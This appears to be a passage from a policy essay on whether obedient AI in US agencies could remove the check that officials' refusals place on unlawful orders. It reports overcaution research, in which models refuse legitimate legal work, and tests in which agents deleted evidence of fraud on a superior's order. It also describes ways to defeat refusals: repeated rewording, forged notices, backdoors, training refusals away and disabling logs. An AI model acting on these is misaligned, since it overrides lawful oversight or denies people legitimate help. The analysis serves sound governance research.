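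None of these works mentions Schedule F. *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses government employees in general, and Schneier and Sanders wrote about the pressure in early 2025 on federal staff to leave. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest, because they list legal protection among the reasons officials resist unlawful orders. They published in May 2026, a month before the first transfers removed that protection from some officials. Its loss reduces one of the differences between those officials and an obedient AI.

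### How the number of people affects the odds

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the two routes differ. Suppose that carrying out an unlawful order requires 20 officials to cooperate, and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If AI does most of the work and only three officials have to cooperate, the chance is 0.9^3, or about 73 percent.

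Making officials easier to fire changes a different number, the chance that each one refuses. If fear of dismissal cuts it from 10 to 5 percent, the results are:

| Chance that each official refuses | Nobody refuses, 20 officials | Nobody refuses, 3 officials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 73 percent |
| 5 percent | 36 percent | 86 percent |

In this example, cutting the number of officials helps the leader more than halving each official's chance of refusing. To get the same 73 percent through fear alone, the leader would have to reduce that chance to about 1.6 percent.

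Real officials do not decide independently. They talk to one another and read the same legal advice, and one refusal can encourage others. A single refusal may not stop anything if the leader can give the task to someone else. On AXRP, Davidson gave an extreme case of a coup in which only 10 percent of military AI systems are loyal to the plotter, which could be enough if the other 90 percent do nothing in a crisis. The calculation therefore applies better to a payment that needs a chain of approvals than to an action that a few willing people can carry out alone.

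Copies of one AI model would be much less independent than officials. Suppose that 20 copies do the work, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the model's training leads it to refuse this kind of order. If the copies have the same instructions and information, they will nearly always respond in the same way, so the chance that none refuses is about 90 percent, compared with 12 percent for the 20 officials. The average number of refusals is two for both groups, but the officials' refusals are spread across most attempts, while the copies' refusals are concentrated in about one attempt out of ten, when all 20 refuse.

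In practice, copies of an AI system would vary somewhat, because AI output is partly random and each copy may see different documents. That variation could help a leader who can keep rewording an order until one copy complies, if one is all the leader needs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone with a lot of computing power could search systematically for arguments that persuade a military AI system to obey. A human official who had already refused would probably recognize a reworded order and could warn colleagues.

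The same uniformity could also strengthen the check. If developers trained a model to reliably refuse a type of unlawful order, it would refuse at all 20 points, including those where a frightened official might have given in. Using models from several companies would make the responses less uniform, unless the companies had trained them in similar ways.

### How much US agencies have automated

The best official measure of AI in civilian agencies is an annual inventory from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The edition published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the 2025 uses. Common uses included summarizing text, finding patterns in data, making predictions and running chatbots.

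The growth is real but hard to measure. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found a similar near-doubling at 11 agencies, from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the 2025 increase at 69 percent, which implies a higher starting figure than OMB's. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the rise probably reflected new uses, better reporting and NASA's increase. NASA listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260 percent, and accounts for about a fifth of the growth in OMB's count.

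A count of uses also does not measure how much work AI has taken over. A tool that helps one office sort its mail can count the same as one that helps decide thousands of claims. Agencies report their own figures, and Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE. That is a serious gap, because Schneier and Sanders were worried about DOGE's plans.

The government's guidance on automation is about routine work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, released a handbook on eliminating, optimizing and automating tasks. GSA presents automation as a way to give employees more time for important work, and does not propose replacing officials who make policy. The handbook came out on 3 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Trump moved the first employees into Schedule Policy/Career the same day, but nothing indicates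 that the two were coordinated.

GSA also aims to shift a million hours of its own work away from low-value tasks over fiscal years 2026 and 2027. It had already saved hundreds of thousands of hours, according to GovExec's *GSA to publish ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026). At about 2,080 working hours a year, a million hours over two years equals the work of roughly 240 full-time employees, which is useful to a single agency but tiny in a federal workforce of more than two million.

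Routine work still matters to the argument. Schneier and Sanders's examples, such as deciding who receives benefits or whom to investigate, are largely routine decisions. A leader could carry out an unlawful policy by changing how an AI system makes those decisions, and the front-line staff who would once have noticed the change might no longer see the cases.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would bring agencies closer to replacing whole jobs. By late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agencies have been slower to use them. A survey of federal IT leaders, reported by GovExec, found growing interest and more pilots, along with gaps in oversight and data. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, though they expect it to. Agencies are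 therefore far from running without officials, but the argument does not require full replacement, because a leader gains something whenever an unlawful order needs fewer people.

### Decisions that still need a human officer

The law limits how small that number can get. Congress gives many powers to particular officers. For example, cabinet secretaries issue regulations and contracting officers sign contracts. Officials with significant authority must also be appointed as the Constitution requires. Because these rules were written for human officeholders, an agency could not simply give such an office to an AI system.

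It is less clear how much of the decision the officer has to make personally. A contracting officer's signature would look the same whether they read the file for a week or approved an AI recommendation in seconds. O'Keefe and colleagues treat two questions as open: when requirements for human involvement make someone truly accountable for what AI does, and how to strengthen those requirements when they do not.

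The executive branch has added its own rules, which require agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" uses of AI. FedScoop found that agencies differ widely in how many such uses they disclose. Agencies can also grant waivers, which they must report under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Because these rules come from an OMB memorandum, a president could have OMB rewrite them without Congress's approval.

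A signature requirement preserves a chance to refuse only if the person signing has the time and information to recognize an illegal order. The signer may also be easy to remove. Cabinet secretaries and other political appointees serve at the president's pleasure, and a career official who signs may now be in Schedule Policy/Career. If AI prepared everything for signature, a leader would need the agreement of only a few people and could dismiss most of them at will.

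## Whether officials' refusals restrain leaders, and whether AI systems could do the same

Replacing officials with obedient AI removes a check on leaders only if officials' refusals restrain them. Three well-known cases suggest that refusals can do so, though often without stopping the order.

### Three refusals

On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had demanded Nixon's White House tapes. Richardson resigned instead. The deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the third in line, fired Cox that evening. The press called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre. The refusals delayed the firing by a few hours and made the order a national scandal. Within days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes, and the Justice Department soon had a new special prosecutor.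 Nixon resigned the following August. Richardson and Ruckelshaus were political appointees whom Nixon could dismiss at will, so civil service tenure played no part in their decisions.

In February 2025 the Justice Department's leaders ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, resigned rather than do it, and wrote to the attorney general that the department was trading the case for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement. Adams and the department denied any deal. At least six more prosecutors in New York and Washington resigned before a career lawyer agreed to sign the request. Judge Dale Ho granted it in April, because a court cannot make the government prosecute. But Ho closed the case permanently, while the department had wanted to keep the option of reviving it, which would have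 given it a hold over the mayor. Several of those who resigned were career lawyers, and by resigning they gave up the chance to use their job protection.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to vote it down. Commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag the lawmakers out and did not do so. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the outcome partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who did their jobs half-heartedly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also credits the commanders with probably preventing something worse. As soldiers, they were outside the civil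 service rules and risked prosecution for disobedience.

The results differed partly because the orders needed different numbers of people. Nixon and the Justice Department each needed one signature and could ask one official after another until somebody signed. Yoon needed many soldiers to act at once, with a vote only an hour or two away, so their hesitation was enough to thwart him. Where one willing person can do the job, a refusal mainly causes delay and publicity, which help only if Congress, a court or the public then acts.

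None of these cases tested whether job protection makes officials more willing to refuse. They are also famous because the refusals had consequences, and officials who complied quietly, or who refused and achieved nothing, are less well documented.

A leader can also make refusals less likely in advance. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, lists the senior officers whom Trump removed in 2025, including the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal. Brooks also argues that the armed forces are no longer the main means of coercion, now that cyberattacks, AI and disinformation can threaten institutions. If so, the South Korean example is less reassuring, because a leader who coerces opponents with data and software needs far fewer people than Yoon did.

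### When officials resist lawful orders

Officials usually resist in less visible ways than resigning. Jennifer Nou, a law professor, has described how they slow their work, build a written record, leak or turn to inspectors general. In *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), she examines officials who defy their superiors openly. Open defiance is easier to defend than hidden resistance because superiors and voters can see it and respond.

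In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), Rebecca Ingber, another law professor, criticizes both the popular picture of a "deep state" that thwarts elected presidents and the popular picture of a benevolent bureaucracy that saves the country from them. She argues that the executive branch is less unified than either picture implies.

One objection is that these methods work just as well against lawful orders. An official who can slow down an illegal purge can also slow down legal deregulation. The Justice Department lawyers who refused to work on the Yale case show that some officials do resist policies they dislike. Resistance to lawful or unlawful orders is hard to count reliably, because officials who stall have good reason to hide it.

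Most of this objection would not apply to a check that consisted only of openly refusing unlawful orders. Developers might be able to design AI systems to act as that kind of check, though nobody can design human officials to do so.

### Training AI to follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed law-following AI in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the core idea, which is that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The proposal is modeled on the law of agency, which covers anyone who acts on another's behalf. An employee who commits fraud on instructions is still liable, so an employer cannot escape the law by delegating. O'Keefe and co-authors want AI agents to have the same "independent obligation to follow the law".

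Forethought supports the idea for government systems but lists basic open questions, such as which laws the AI should have to follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. It also suggests a smaller requirement, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. This might stop a system from helping to cancel an election, but it would not obviously stop the AI that replaced the budget analyst from withholding money that Congress had approved.

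Developers can write such limits into a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and that they use to train it. Anthropic's is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic observes that illegitimate grabs for power have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such a grab, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to object openly, without deception or sabotage, and for now it all but rules out unauthorized whistleblowing, so Claude would be expected to refuse openly as a human official might, but not to leak information.

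However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed to TIME that the constitution does not govern the models deployed to the US military. The comparison with a soldier therefore does not apply to Claude's military use. Forethought wants researchers to write and stress-test specs for government use, and to win broad public support for a minimal set of limits.

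### How models respond in tests

Some models reliably refuse openly authoritarian requests. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, at six levels of difficulty, inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. AI judges scored the responses out of 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

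At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine programming help with software plainly written for repression or manipulation, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database. All five models complied almost every time, though Claude occasionally raised a concern or refused. This result matters more for government than the results of the direct requests, because most AI systems working on an unlawful government program would receive it as a series of ordinary tasks. A junior clerk might also miss the purpose of such tasks, but in Hall's tests it was evident from the code.

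*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests to take power from another party. The rate rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. Models refused requests about power in a government setting more often than average. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which would matter in an agency where one AI system passes instructions to another. A low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure, because the requests did not specify any illegal means and many power shifts are legitimate, such as winning a promotion over a rival.

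*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test closer to an unlawful order from a superior, in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Some agents refused or tried to get help for the victim. Others deleted the messages, some after explicitly putting the chief executive's commands above the law. The setting was a company, and an unlawful order in government would more often come with a legal justification.

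*WARBENCH* (2026) scores AI models on their compliance with the laws of war in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent and a small Llama model scored 31 percent. How often a model refused was a poor guide to how well it followed those laws when it did answer.

Models can also refuse requests they should accept. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), giving small models an ordinary legal role made them refuse legitimate criminal-law work 2 to 20 times as often. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. Such a model might refuse to help a citizen resist an unlawful decree.

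### How a leader could get past the refusals

Leaders can get around refusals most easily where the law is unclear. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that agencies treat as binding, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to prevent it from approving harmful uses of AI through biased opinions. Developers could limit the damage by training AI systems to refuse only clear violations and to treat court orders as decisive. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of government AI that complies with court orders automatically, a guarantee that human officials do not offer. That guarantee would apply only after a court had ruled, and they warn that AI may let an agency act before a court can step in.

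A leader could also lie to the system. If someone feeds it a forged notice that Congress has canceled a program's funding, even a system that always follows the law will withhold the money. Giving the system access to official records and requiring a second approval from outside the agency would catch crude lies. A backdoor, hidden behavior that makes a system break the law under certain conditions, would be harder to detect.

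The most serious obstacle to using AI refusals to restrain leaders is that whoever controls a model can train its refusals away. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) modified a small military model, raising the share of test questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points while reducing its performance on other military tasks by only about 2 percent. Their motive was reasonable, since models refuse many legitimate military questions, and they argue for closed military models that never refuse.

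Congress could require agencies to use only AI models that an outside body has tested, and to prove that they are running the tested version. A president who wanted a more obedient version would then need the cooperation of engineers and auditors, who could refuse. This is a real safeguard, but it relies on those people to preserve the AI's ability to refuse.

Even a model that refused reliably would raise a question of legitimacy. Hall takes seriously the objection that a democracy already has elections and courts to govern what officials do, and that private companies should not be able to overrule them. A human official who refuses at least holds public office, whereas an unelected company that writes a refusal into its model makes the choice for every copy. The best reply is that Congress could write the limits itself, so that the company would be building what the law required. Forethought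 sees an opportunity to do this in the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

For now, the limits on government AI come mostly from contracts, and in 2026 a dispute over one of them reached the courts. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that defense contractors could not do business with it.

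Anthropic could not technically enforce the two restrictions or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin held in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which he wrote had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Together with the contract dispute, this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential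 contract term, not for its opinions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The appeals ruling is bad news for law-following AI. If refusals trained into a model can count toward a national security risk, a company that builds a model to refuse unlawful orders may lose the government as a customer. The Pentagon might answer that it asked only for lawful uses and would have accepted a model that refused only unlawful ones, but it is unlikely to let the model decide which uses are lawful. The ruling may matter less for civilian agencies, since the statute concerns technology that threatens national security.

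Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the government would not have to buy a model with limits it dislikes. Congress could impose limits on every supplier, but Forethought notes that no rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military, and only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons.

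### Records, alerts and other checks

Other proposals would work even if the AI obeyed every order. Forethought wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Officials who agree in person to do something illegal may leave no record. Forethought argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than human staff, because models write out their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behavior.

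Logs are the best reason to think that automation could strengthen oversight, but their value depends on who holds them. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the supplier from keeping any data, which can leave the agency with the only copy. A leader who can order an unlawful payment may also be able to order staff to switch off the logging. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced its answer.

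Automatic alerts would inform overseers even when an agency withheld its records. Forethought suggests that systems could flag suspicious AI behavior to congressional committees or to a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance requests. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could also comply with congressional subpoenas automatically. The alerts would need careful tuning, since a committee that received thousands of false alarms would stop reading them. A president would probably object that the Constitution lets the executive control its own secrets. Alerts would also help only if the people who received them acted, just as Richardson's resignation hurt Nixon because Congress and the public reacted.

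Buying AI from several suppliers would make it harder for one company to build a hidden loyalty into systems across the whole government, but it could also help a leader find a supplier whose models obey. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. AI refusals would be a stronger check if sensitive actions required models from two companies to agree, so that a refusal by either could stop them.

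Forethought's proposals that concern people rather than AI systems may matter most in the near term. It wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field to be free to talk to Congress. Once an agency automates, its remaining employees, such as the engineers who write a system's instructions and the staff who read its logs, will be more important as witnesses. Any of them in Schedule Policy/Career would still be unable to appeal to an outside body if the agency fired them for speaking up.
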